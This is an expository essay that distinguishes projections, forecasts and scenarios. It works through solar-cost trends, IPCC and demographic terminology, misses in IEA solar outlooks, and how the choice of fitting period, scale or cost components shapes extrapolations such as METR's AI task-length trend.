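# Projections, forecasts and scenarios of future technology, and when each one misleads

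## What a projection, a forecast and a scenario each claim

A projection is a statement of what will happen if given assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. A forecast, or prediction, is an unconditional statement of what will happen or how likely it is. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, usually one of a set and usually without a probability.

Projections, forecasts and scenarios are hard to tell apart because each can give the same number for the same future year. They differ in what the author claims about that number. A reader who mistakes one for another may trust the number too much, or may blame the author for a prediction the author never made.

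### One question and three answers

In 2013 a solar photovoltaic panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Suppose someone asked that year what a panel would cost in 2030.

One way to answer is to continue the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the average fall in module costs since 1980 at about 10% a year. They work with a generalized version of Moore's law, the regularity that a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Without its random part, it reads:

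p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(0) is the cost at the start, t is the number of years and μ is the yearly rate of change. With p(0) = 0.82, μ = −0.10 and t = 17, the cost in 2030 is about $0.15. This is a projection, which has the form "if A, then X". If module costs keep falling at their past rate, a watt will cost about 15 cents in 2030.

A slip in the working would show the conditional statement to be mistaken, and so would A coming true without X. In this example only a slip is possible, because the 15 cents follows from the assumed 10% yearly fall by arithmetic. In a climate model, A is a path of emissions and X is an amount of warming, and the physics that links them could be wrong. If A does not happen, the conditional statement can still be true. Had the yearly fall slowed to 5%, a module would cost about 35 cents in 2030, but a 10% fall would still lead to 15 cents. People dispute whether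 the person who chose the 10% would then have made an error.

What may a reader infer from the projection? Only how the price depends on the trend. To get from there to a probability for X, the reader needs more:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

The projection concerns only the first term, P(X given A). Someone who reads "15 cents" as the price to expect is implicitly assuming that P(A) is close to 1. A conditional forecast gives an explicit probability for X, assuming that a named event or decision occurs, but it doesn't estimate P(A) either.

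From experience with many technologies, Farmer and Lafond also calculate a probability of roughly 5% that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This forecast is unconditional and has the form "X has probability p", so the 5% has to account for tariffs, silicon shortages, inventions and everything else that might move the price.

A single outcome can refute a probabilistic forecast only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%. If modules did cost a dollar in 2030, that alone would not show the 5% to be wrong, since things with a 5% probability happen one time in twenty. To test any other probability, a critic has to compare a series of forecasts with what happened. The probability is still useful for planning. A firm that would lose $10 million if prices failed to fall can enter an expected loss of $500,000 in its plans, which it could not calculate from a projection. A forecaster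 can also give one figure and leave out the probabilities. "Modules will cost 15 cents in 2030" is a forecast, even though it gives the same number as the projection. Farmer and Lafond see little value in such point forecasts unless they are very accurate, and consider them dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take them seriously.

A scenario claims that "X could come about by this route". In an invented scenario for solar modules, importing countries impose tariffs and governments withdraw their subsidies after 2013. Half the factories close. The survivors face little competition and stop investing in new production lines, and in 2030 a module costs 85 cents. A contradiction between two steps, or a step that physics or economics rules out, would count against this scenario. The later fall in actual prices does not make it mistaken. The reader can infer that the outcome is possible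 and what it would take to get there, and can check whether a plan would survive it, but cannot infer how likely it is.

A person in 2013 could have held all three views at once: the trend, if it lasts, leads to 15 cents; the chance of no fall at all is about 5%; and a trade war is one thing that could prevent a fall. By the conjunction rule, several events together can never be more probable than any one of them, so anyone who accepts the 5% forecast must give the whole scenario of tariffs and closures a probability of at most 5%.

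### What climate scientists mean by the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines all three terms in its glossaries. Its *Annex II Glossary* (2022) defines a projection as a course that one or more quantities might take in the future, often computed with a model. Unlike a prediction, a projection is conditional on assumptions, for example about economic and technological development, "that may or may not be realised". *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, in the physical-science volume of the same assessment, defines a climate prediction or climate forecast as the result of an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. Small differences in that state can grow, so these predictions are usually probabilistic. The *Annex I Glossary* to the synthesis report defines a scenario as a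 plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

Climate researchers first write a scenario of future emissions, then feed it to a climate model. The simulated response is the projection, so the scenario is the A in "if A, then X". The IPCC also uses "climate scenario" for a simplified picture of the future climate that other researchers build, often from projections, to study its consequences. A scenario can therefore be either the input to a projection or something built from one, which may be one reason people confuse the two words.

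Some climate scientists do not keep to this usage. In a survey that Bray and von Storch (2009) reported in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, about 29% of respondents associated probable developments with projections, and about 20% associated possible developments with predictions, both against the official guidance. Bray (2013), in a later post with the same title, reported that the results changed little when the survey was repeated, with figures of 28% and 16%.

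The survey questions use the words "probable" and "possible", while the IPCC's definition depends on whether a statement is conditional. A scientist might work out the most probable warming under one emissions scenario and correctly call the result a projection, and so could be among the 29% without confusing the terms. A more direct question in the repeat survey asked what scientists are more inclined to make from a scenario simulation run on a climate model. Of those who had taken part in the IPCC's work, 83% answered a projection and 12% a prediction. Among the rest, the split was 69% to 23%. Newcomers were the most likely to answer "prediction", with about 35% of those with up to five years' experience doing so, against 15% of those with more than fifteen. Bray's post gives no head counts for these groups, so the exact differences between them deserve little weight, but even on this more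 direct question a sizable minority gave answers that don't match the IPCC's glossary.

Bray wondered whether something was lacking in science education. A commenter on the post offered a kinder explanation. In physics or economics, a hypothesis "predicts" a result, and the researcher then checks whether it occurs. A prediction of this kind is what follows from an assumption, which is nearly what the IPCC means by a projection. The younger scientists may have been using the word in this ordinary scientific sense.

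The climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. went further in the same discussion and called the distinction false, arguing that the IPCC's projections are "what if" predictions. Von Storch replied that terminology cannot be false because it is a matter of agreement, and that this terminology usefully separates the possible from the probable. Von Storch is right about terminology, but Pielke's phrase fairly describes the logical form of a projection. Readers who remember the "what if" will not be badly misled by either term.

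*Why the term prediction is overused* (Verstegen and Scheider, 2023) offers a way to tell whether an unlabeled model result is a prediction or a projection, based on how the modelers treat the outside conditions it depends on. If they believe they know those conditions and hold them at their expected values, as in weather models, the output is a prediction. If they vary the conditions to see what difference they make, the output is a projection. In the paper's example, researchers simulate pedestrians in a city and vary the share of walkers who use each way of choosing a route, to see where crowds form. Verstegen and Scheider add that modelers are often fairly sure the conditions in a projection will not come about unless somebody acts.

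### Demographers and energy agencies

Demographers adopted the distinction out of embarrassment. According to Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, P. K. Whelpton, the pioneer of the field, called his figures for future population "estimates", and nobody was particular about the wording until the mid-1940s, when the birth rate unexpectedly began to rise. Statistical agencies in the United States, Canada and elsewhere had published figures that were plainly going wrong. Demand was too strong for them to stop publishing, but they did not want the public to think their census counts were just as unreliable. So they began to present the figures as projections, which only showed what followed from stated assumptions.

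Users kept treating the figures as forecasts. In Keyfitz's reconstruction, they reasoned that a census office would not have chosen those assumptions unless it found them reasonable, which is hard to fault. Keyfitz regards the arrangement as a useful fiction, since the agency escaped blame and the public got its numbers.

By 1982 two of the main producers of population projections were presenting their results differently. The US Census Bureau stated its assumptions, among them a constant net immigration of 450,000 people a year, and did not mention that anyone might use the results as forecasts. The United Nations described its medium variant as the more likely course and its high and low variants as a plausible range around it. By the definitions above, the medium variant is a forecast, though the UN did not say how likely it was in numbers. The National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion*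 (2000) calls the UN's world projections forecasts and measures their errors, which ranged from 1% to 7%.

Energy agencies favor the word "scenario". The best-known scenarios come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes the *World Energy Outlook*. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) introduces three main scenarios and describes none of them as a forecast. But *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy, diversification and cooperation* (2025), the IEA's announcement of the same edition, calls the *Outlook* an authoritative source of energy "projections".

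Both words fit because the scenarios are built differently. For the Current Policies Scenario and the Stated Policies Scenario, the analysts set starting conditions and then examine where they lead. The IEA calls these two exploratory and notes that neither aims at a particular outcome. They are projections in logical form, with a set of policies as the A. For the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, the analysts fix the goal first and then map a pathway to it. The 2026 edition has more variety, and Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, counts five possible energy futures in it.

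Even careful writers confuse these labels. Farmer and Lafond project that solar energy will account for 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if its past growth continues. They compare this with the IEA's "hi-Ren" (high renewables) scenario, in which photovoltaics generate 16% of electricity in 2050, but then call that scenario the agency's "optimistic forecast". The comparison may still indicate how cautious the agency is, but it treats a trend projection and a scenario as though both were statements of what will happen.

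### Sorting by the question asked

Since the labels vary so much from field to field, it can help to ignore them and ask what the reader wants to know. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort studies of the future in this way, under three questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how can a specific target be reached? They divide each group in two. FoAM's *scenario methods*, a wiki page on the subject, lists the results:

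| Question | Group | Types |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Predictive | Forecasts, what-if |
| What can happen? | Explorative | External, strategic |
| How can a specific target be reached? | Normative | Preserving, transforming |

The IEA's net-zero pathway answers the third question, which is distinct from the others, so it is a mistake to grade the pathway as a forecast of 2050.

Börjeson and colleagues call everything in the table a scenario, including forecasts. They concede that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have rejected this usage, but defend it because many practitioners talk that way. The IPCC's glossary excludes forecasts from its definition of "scenario". Calling something a scenario can therefore rule out a probability claim in a document that uses the IPCC's definition, but not in one that uses the broader definition.

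### Four more terms

The horizon of a statement is the time between making it and the date it concerns. In the solar example, the horizon is 17 years. "Long-range" means a horizon of ten years or more. Keyfitz observes that demographers practically know what the population will be in five years and have no hope of knowing what it will be in the 22nd century, so the arguments are about the years between. A long horizon also delays correction. An economist who forecasts unemployment learns the result within months, while a demographer typically waits 20 or 30 years, about the length of a career.

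A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable past cases, so it can depend heavily on which class is chosen. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of coal shows no long-term trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Someone who classed solar modules with other sources of energy in 2013 would have expected little further fall in price, but a much larger one if they had classed them with other manufactured technologies.

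Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. Farmer and Lafond could justify their 5% probability only because they had first tested their method on the past costs of 53 technologies.

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generated past data, after which the old pattern no longer holds. The cost of building coal-fired power plants, for example, fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. An analyst who had extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong, even with correct arithmetic. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their own data but concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. Their evidence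 covers unit costs, mostly at horizons of up to 20 years.

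## How projections carry present assumptions into the future

To make a projection from data, an analyst chooses a quantity, a range of past years and a type of curve, adjusts the curve to fit the data, and then extends it into future years. Extrapolation, the last step, is mechanical, but the earlier choices require judgment. The beliefs behind those choices remain built into the projection for every later year.

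### Fitting a curve and extending it

Most projections use one of three curves. A straight line, y = a + bt, adds the same amount each year. An exponential, y = ae^(rt), multiplies by the same factor each year. An S-curve starts like an exponential, then bends and levels off at a ceiling K. The most common version is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + ce^(−rt))

While y is far below K, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula comes close to (K/c)e^(rt), an ordinary exponential.

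Taking the logarithm of the exponential gives log y = log a + rt, a straight line with slope r. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1 to 10 takes up as much space as 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which an analyst can extend with a ruler.

Early data often cannot show which curve is right. Suppose an invented technology stands at 100 units in year 0 and at 146 in year 4, with readings in between. Here are a line, an exponential and an S-curve with a ceiling of 300, all drawn through the first and last readings:

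| Year | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 123 | 121 | 123 |
| 4 | 146 | 146 | 146 |
| 10 | 216 | 259 | 214 |
| 30 | 448 | 1,745 | 295 |

Over the first four years the curves stay within 2% of each other, so ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. By year 30 the exponential is almost six times as high as the S-curve. The ceiling is just as hard to estimate from the early data, because an S-curve that levels off at 500 fits the same readings equally well and reaches 458 in year 30.

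### The wrong growth rate: solar power at the IEA

The International Energy Agency's solar projections are the best-documented case of a badly chosen curve. According to *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017), the agency projected between 1998 and 2010 that solar capacity would grow by 16% to 32% a year. Actual growth ranged from 20% to 72% and averaged 38%.

Compounding turns a moderate error in the growth rate into a large error in the total. Capacity that grows 19% a year increases about 5.7-fold in ten years, while at 38% a year it increases about 25-fold. A twofold error in the rate therefore becomes a more than fourfold error after ten years and a 19-fold error after twenty.

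Later editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* had an even flatter curve. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey discusses a well-known graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual installations. In the New Policies Scenario, the agency's main scenario at the time, annual additions of solar capacity stayed at about their latest level, so total capacity grew in a straight line. Each year the IEA moved the starting point up to the newest figure and again projected nearly constant additions.

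The peer-reviewed study *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (Lopez et al., 2025) compared the 1993 to 2022 editions of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) World Energy Outlook with what happened. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report in a pv magazine column that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were far too low. The highest solar capacity in any of these editions comes from the 2022 net-zero pathway, in which yearly additions peak at 657 gigawatts (GW) in 2040. The world installed 593 GW in 2024. The pathway is not a forecast, but it describes a very rapid transformation of the energy system, and its fastest building rate was only about a tenth above what the industry reached two years later.

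An outlook could get total demand right and solar badly wrong because solar was a small part of the total for most of those years. The errors also differed by energy source. In *Hits and Misses*, the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. (2025) examined the same data and found that the editions of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive rise in coal power, a projection the IEA had lowered substantially by 2010. Nuclear power has trailed all of the agency's goal-based scenarios since 2010.

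Breyer has long criticized the IEA, and Breyer's group publishes its own scenarios with about four times as much solar capacity in 2050 as the IEA's highest figure. These are reasons for caution about the group's view of what the IEA should have assumed, but they have little bearing on the comparison with installed capacity. Pielke Jr., who criticizes the IEA's goal-based scenarios for including too little energy, also finds that solar growth far exceeded the projections.

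Koomey thinks the flat line survived so many editions because the modelers treated government policy as the main driver of solar growth, so a scenario with constant policy got constant additions. Koomey sees two contradictions in this. If policy had produced the exponential growth of the previous decade, keeping the policy should have kept the growth. And the cost of solar panels had fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so two decades of additions at around 100 GW a year would have made panels much cheaper, which should have raised sales. Koomey also suspects that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on wind and solar power, by analogy with a US government energy model in which Koomey and colleagues had earlier found such limits holding back wind power even under high carbon taxes.

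Creutzig blames the way energy models simplify behavior. Many represented a mix of climate policies as a single carbon price, and so left out the effect of programs such as Germany's guaranteed payments for solar electricity. They also assumed that buyers always choose the cheapest option, although many households paid extra for rooftop panels.

Some of the error was already in the starting costs. In 2015 the Energy Watch Group, an advocacy organization, noted that solar had already reached the investment costs that the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040 (pv magazine, *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO*, 2015). The large economic models behind many climate studies have had the same problem. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 scenarios from 13 such models with their own statistical forecasts.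 In 85% of the scenarios, solar investment costs in 2040 were above the median forecast. Many of the scenarios also overstated what solar cost at the time. Once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected those starting values, most of the scenarios agreed well with the forecasts, which suggests that the modelers' assumptions about how fast costs would fall were reasonable.

The 2025 edition again projects nearly flat solar additions. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that additions in the Current Policies Scenario average about 540 GW a year to 2035, close to the IEA's own count for 2024. Additions in 2025 were already above 600 GW, up about 12%, and brought the world total to about 2,800 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. This time the agency has specific reasons to expect a pause. Its medium-term report,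 which pv magazine covered, projects that additions will slow slightly between 2026 and 2028 because of policy changes in China and the United States. The earlier misses do not prove that the new projection is wrong, but they justify asking what it implies. Starting from 2,800 GW, constant additions of 540 GW mean a steep fall in the growth rate, from 19% in the first year to 7% in the tenth. That holds whether or not one accepts the IEA's reply that its scenarios are not forecasts.

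### Which years to fit

An analyst who has chosen an exponential curve still has to decide which years of data to fit it to. METR, a research nonprofit, publishes a measure of AI progress that shows how much a projection can depend on that choice.

METR collected software tasks and timed skilled people doing them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. For each of 228 tasks, METR usually had about four people try it and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurements and took an expert's estimate. AI systems then attempted each task several times. For each system, METR fits the equation

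log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers estimated from the results. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, which gives the length of task the system completes half the time. METR calls this its "time horizon". It is a measure of task difficulty in human working time, unrelated to the horizon of a forecast, so "task length" is a safer name here. For GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, it is about 4 minutes.

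Plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the task lengths lie near a straight line, but its slope depends on the years. The doubling time had been about 210 days, or seven months, over the whole record since 2019, about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writing in August of that year. At the end of 2025 the longest measured task length was about 5 hours. Extending each rate from there gives:

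| Years fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | End of 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 210 days | 3.3 times | 17 hours | 2,100 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 20 hours | 4,700 hours |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times | 33 hours | 59,000 hours |

Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, the projections for 2030 range from about one year of human work to 29 years. Every row has the same quantity, starting point and type of curve.

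Choosing which period to extrapolate from means judging whether the trend broke around 2024. A long period has more data points and less noise, but after a break it includes years that no longer matter. With a short period, a forecaster can mistake a few lucky releases for a new trend. Forecasts between the older trend and the faster one did badly here. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits often placing forecasts halfway between the two, while progress stayed on the faster one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated in January that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised the guess to 24 in case the speedup was real. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

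That reading has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is compatible with both almost no progress since the previous model and a thirteenfold jump. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the best models could already complete nearly all the tasks in the test, few of which were very long. A stricter version of the measure requires 80% success instead of 50%. According to Todd, the best AI reached 3 hours on that version by April, while most forecasters had not expected this until the end of the year. METR added the last point to the original plot in May.

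In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's successor to the plot. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new plot includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The summary gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months, well below the seven months for the full record.

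A careful choice of endpoints can produce a more dramatic rate. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's result for GPT-5 at the 80% level as 25 minutes. A model from the scenario *AI 2027* had put the figure at 4 hours by the end of 2025. A commenter replied that an eightfold rise within the year was hard to imagine, and took this as strong evidence against the model. The commenter was right about 2025. But the rise from 25 minutes in August to 3 hours by the following April was sevenfold, with a doubling time of less than three months. Few people would extend that rate for five years, though it comes from the same plot as the other rates.

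Errors in the human times affect the trend less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the whole line on a logarithmic scale sits too high, but its slope is unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

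A comparison of two rates also depends on the period chosen as the baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That baseline begins at about the same time as the faster trend, so the speedup would probably look larger if measured against the years before 2024. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

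### Equal steps on unequal scales

Todd says some forecasts were also too slow because a rise from 2% to 4% on a test looks only a fifth as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, though both are doublings and so equal on a logarithmic scale. If scores have been doubling at a steady pace, the next score after 10% will be 20%, but someone who expects another gain of two percentage points would predict 12%.

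A plain logarithmic scale stops working near the top of a test, since a score of 60% cannot double. The usual remedy is to use the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), as METR does for its tasks. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, so the two steps are still about the same size. Going from 10% to 12% is a smaller step, since it multiplies the odds by only 1.23.

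Suppose an AI's odds of answering a question correctly quadruple every year, starting from a score of 2%. Over the next five years, its score rises to about 8%, 25%, 57%, 84% and 95%. The score follows a logistic S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though its log-odds increase by the same amount each year. Someone who extended the first year's gain in a straight line would predict 13% for the second year instead of 25%.

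Todd's own forecasts went wrong in this way. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

A related problem with task length is that its users tend to treat equal multiples of human time as equal steps in difficulty. METR's equation builds this in, because the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as log₂(t) rises. Nguyen and Fithian instead replace log₂(t) with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all the AI systems. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. An AI that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes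 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have multiplied their task length by ten. Their model also predicts success on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that task lengths have grown exponentially, but it is a mistake to read each doubling as the same gain in ability.

### When the parts move at different speeds

A total can follow a smooth trend for decades while its parts behave differently. Anyone who extends that trend assumes that the parts will keep their proportions, but in wind power the proportions change.

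Baumgärtner and Farmer divided the cost of solar and wind electricity into components, using about 20,000 data points from some 65 countries. They write the cost of a unit of electricity as

cost = (I × C + O) / Y

where I is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, C is the share of it that investors must recover each year, O is the yearly running cost and Y is the electricity that a kilowatt produces in a year. They then split I into the main piece of equipment (a solar module or a wind turbine) and everything else, from installation to permits.

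For solar, both parts have become about 12% cheaper a year since 1990. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the average cost of everything else has not fallen. In their view, a plausible explanation is that wind turbines became cheaper per kilowatt largely by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size.

Suppose a wind farm costs 100, half for turbines and half for everything else, which is roughly the present split. If turbines become 4% cheaper each year and the rest stays at 50, the farm costs 68 after 25 years and about 56 after 50. Wind investment costs as a whole have fallen by about 3% a year, and extending that rate to the whole farm gives 47 after 25 years and 22 after 50. In the first calculation, the total falls more and more slowly and never goes below 50, because turbines make up less of it as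 they get cheaper.

Using the actual figures, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually approach a floor of about $35. They expect solar power to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. In 1980, wind power cost less than a tenth as much as solar.

The wind result differs from that of simpler models, so it was tested by removing the most recent data and projecting forward. The projections matched actual costs within statistical error. Even so, the floor exists only if non-turbine costs stay flat, and those costs vary widely from country to country. If installers found a standard way to put up large turbines, the floor would drop. Splitting the total cost replaces one assumption with several, but each is easier to check against data.

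AI capability may also be a mixture of this sort. AI systems improve quickly on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. In METR's November tests, AI systems had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, to get the extrapolated lengths, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. If most of the gap is real, the trend in checkable tasks is a poor guide to whole projects,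 because the time they take will increasingly depend on the parts that improve slowly.

### Room to grow

Exponential growth in a finite world has to stop, and extrapolating it can show the latest date by which that must happen. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at their present rates. Growth in solar and wind must therefore slow before then, although it has so far shown no significant departure from an exponential.

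The slowdown would affect costs too, but how much depends on what makes them fall. Under the generalized Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, x, so cost = bx^(−w). If x grows exponentially, as e^(gt), then cost = be^(−wgt), which is the generalized Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. As long as production grows exponentially, both laws give the same curve, and past data cannot show which is right. Once that growth slows, costs keep falling at the old pace under Moore's law but fall more slowly under Wright's. For solar in 2050, Moore's law gives $8 per megawatt-hour and Wright's gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer regard this gap as small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

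Solar is still growing fast, but its growth has already slowed somewhat. In 2025 the world added 600 GW to a stock of about 2,200 GW, an increase of 27%, well below the average of 38% a year from 1998 to 2010. Farmer and Lafond projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, which is now out of reach. In the IEA's 2022 net-zero pathway, solar supplies 18% of primary energy in 2050 with 15,500 GW of panels. The world had less than a fifth of that capacity at the end of 2025.

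The ceiling in an S-curve can rarely be estimated from the data, as the invented technology showed. It has to come from outside knowledge, such as total energy demand or the number of households, and the result can be very sensitive to it. The same is true of a floor under costs. Creutzig and colleagues put updated solar data into a global energy model and varied the cost at which solar panels stop getting cheaper. Solar supplied 30% of the world's electricity in 2050 with pessimistic floors and up to 50% with optimistic ones.

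*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems often come close to the 100% ceiling of a leading test within two years of its release. A curve that flattens near that ceiling shows that the test has run out of hard questions, and can't be used to tell whether progress has slowed. METR's measure of task length has no fixed maximum, but it needs human times for comparison. If task length doubled every 135 days from 5 hours at the end of 2025, it would reach 80,000 hours, about a 40-year career, in early 2031. If it doubled every 210 days, it would reach that length in early 2034. Long before then, METR would be unable to time people doing the tasks.

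### Testing the assumptions

A reader can test many of these choices with a spreadsheet. The starting value is the easiest to check, so the reader can begin by comparing the projection's figure for this year with the actual one, then calculate the growth rate the projection implies for each future year. If that rate differs sharply from the recent one, the author should be able to name a cause.

The analyst can test the choice of period by refitting the curve from every possible starting year and reporting the slowest and fastest results along with the preferred one. Even a long, consistent trend may not continue. The share of their investment that owners of wind and solar farms must recover each year fell by about 1% a year in most countries from the 1990s to 2020, as interest rates fell. Baumgärtner and Farmer chose not to extend that trend because interest rates rose sharply from 2022.

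An analyst can check the choice of scale by plotting the same data in ordinary units, in logarithms and, for anything with a maximum of 100%, in log-odds. If the trend is straight in only one of these plots, the analyst needs to explain why that scale is the natural one. Projecting each component separately and adding up the results is enough to check the parts. If the sum differs from the projected total, the components are moving at different speeds. To check the room to grow, the analyst extends the curve until it reaches something impossible and notes the date.

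A hindcast tests several choices at once. The analyst hides the most recent years, makes the projection from the rest and compares it with what happened. The test needs enough separate cases to be informative. Baumgärtner and Farmer could test how national costs deviate from the world average because they had dozens of countries. They had only two short series of world averages, one for solar and one for wind, so they did not try to validate those this way and relied instead on earlier tests of other technologies.

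No test on past data can reveal a break that has yet to happen. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for sudden changes as well as following trends, and deciding in advance which observations should lead to a reassessment. One of their examples is an AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, or four doublings from 5 hours. Task length would reach 80 hours around June 2027 at the 2025 rate and around April 2028 at the rate of the full record, so the actual date will help to show which years it was right to fit.

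## Whether a projection can be wrong

When a projection misses, its publisher often replies that it was only a projection. Written out, the defence has three steps:

1. A projection states only what follows from its assumptions.
2. The publisher never asserted that the assumptions would hold.
3. A different outcome therefore refutes nothing that the publisher asserted.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on population forecasting, Ahlburg and Lutz (1999) reject the view that a projection can be wrong only if someone makes an arithmetic error or a similar slip. On that view, a projection is the correctly computed result of a procedure whose form, starting values and rates the analyst has specified.

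The reasoning is valid, because a conditional statement can be true even if its condition is never met, but its premises are disputed. An agency that publishes a population figure for 2050 may be endorsing its assumptions in some way, and it may not have stated them fully enough for any conclusion to follow.

### Impossible yet unavoidable

Keyfitz thought the defence was a response to a real dilemma. A country's population decades ahead depends on its economy, its environment, foreign demand for its goods and much else, so a demographer would have to forecast all of these first. Even perfect knowledge of the past would not reveal what will be new. Yet people cannot act purposefully without some picture of the world in which their actions will take effect. Forecasting is therefore both impossible and unavoidable. Calling the result a "projection" is a useful fiction that makes the agency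 responsible for the arithmetic and leaves the user responsible for treating the result as a forecast.

This division works only if users study the assumptions, choose the set that seems right to them and rely on the demographer only for the calculation. Whelpton once offered 27 projections of population to 1970, one for every combination of three levels each of fertility, mortality and migration. Keyfitz doubted that anyone could hold 27 possibilities in mind and choose among them, though a user could choose a level for each component separately. Users in a hurry skip the assumptions and pick the total they like, and Keyfitz remarked that they might as well choose from a set of random numbers.

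### Objections to the defence

Ahlburg and Lutz begin from the fact that scientists, governments, businesses and the public all want to know what the population will be, and use projections as forecasts because nothing else is available. This need alone is a weak objection, because one person's need for a forecast cannot turn another person's conditional statement into one.

Their argument from selection is harder to answer. A demographer could publish any number of projections, and presumably picks the one, or the central one in a set, that seems most likely. Keyfitz reconstructed similar reasoning by users of projections. Ahlburg and Lutz credit the point to Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1950 that it was hard to see why anyone would present something other than the most likely outcome as the preferred middle projection. A publisher who labels three results "low", "medium" and "high" signals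 a belief that the medium one is the most likely, even with a disclaimer.

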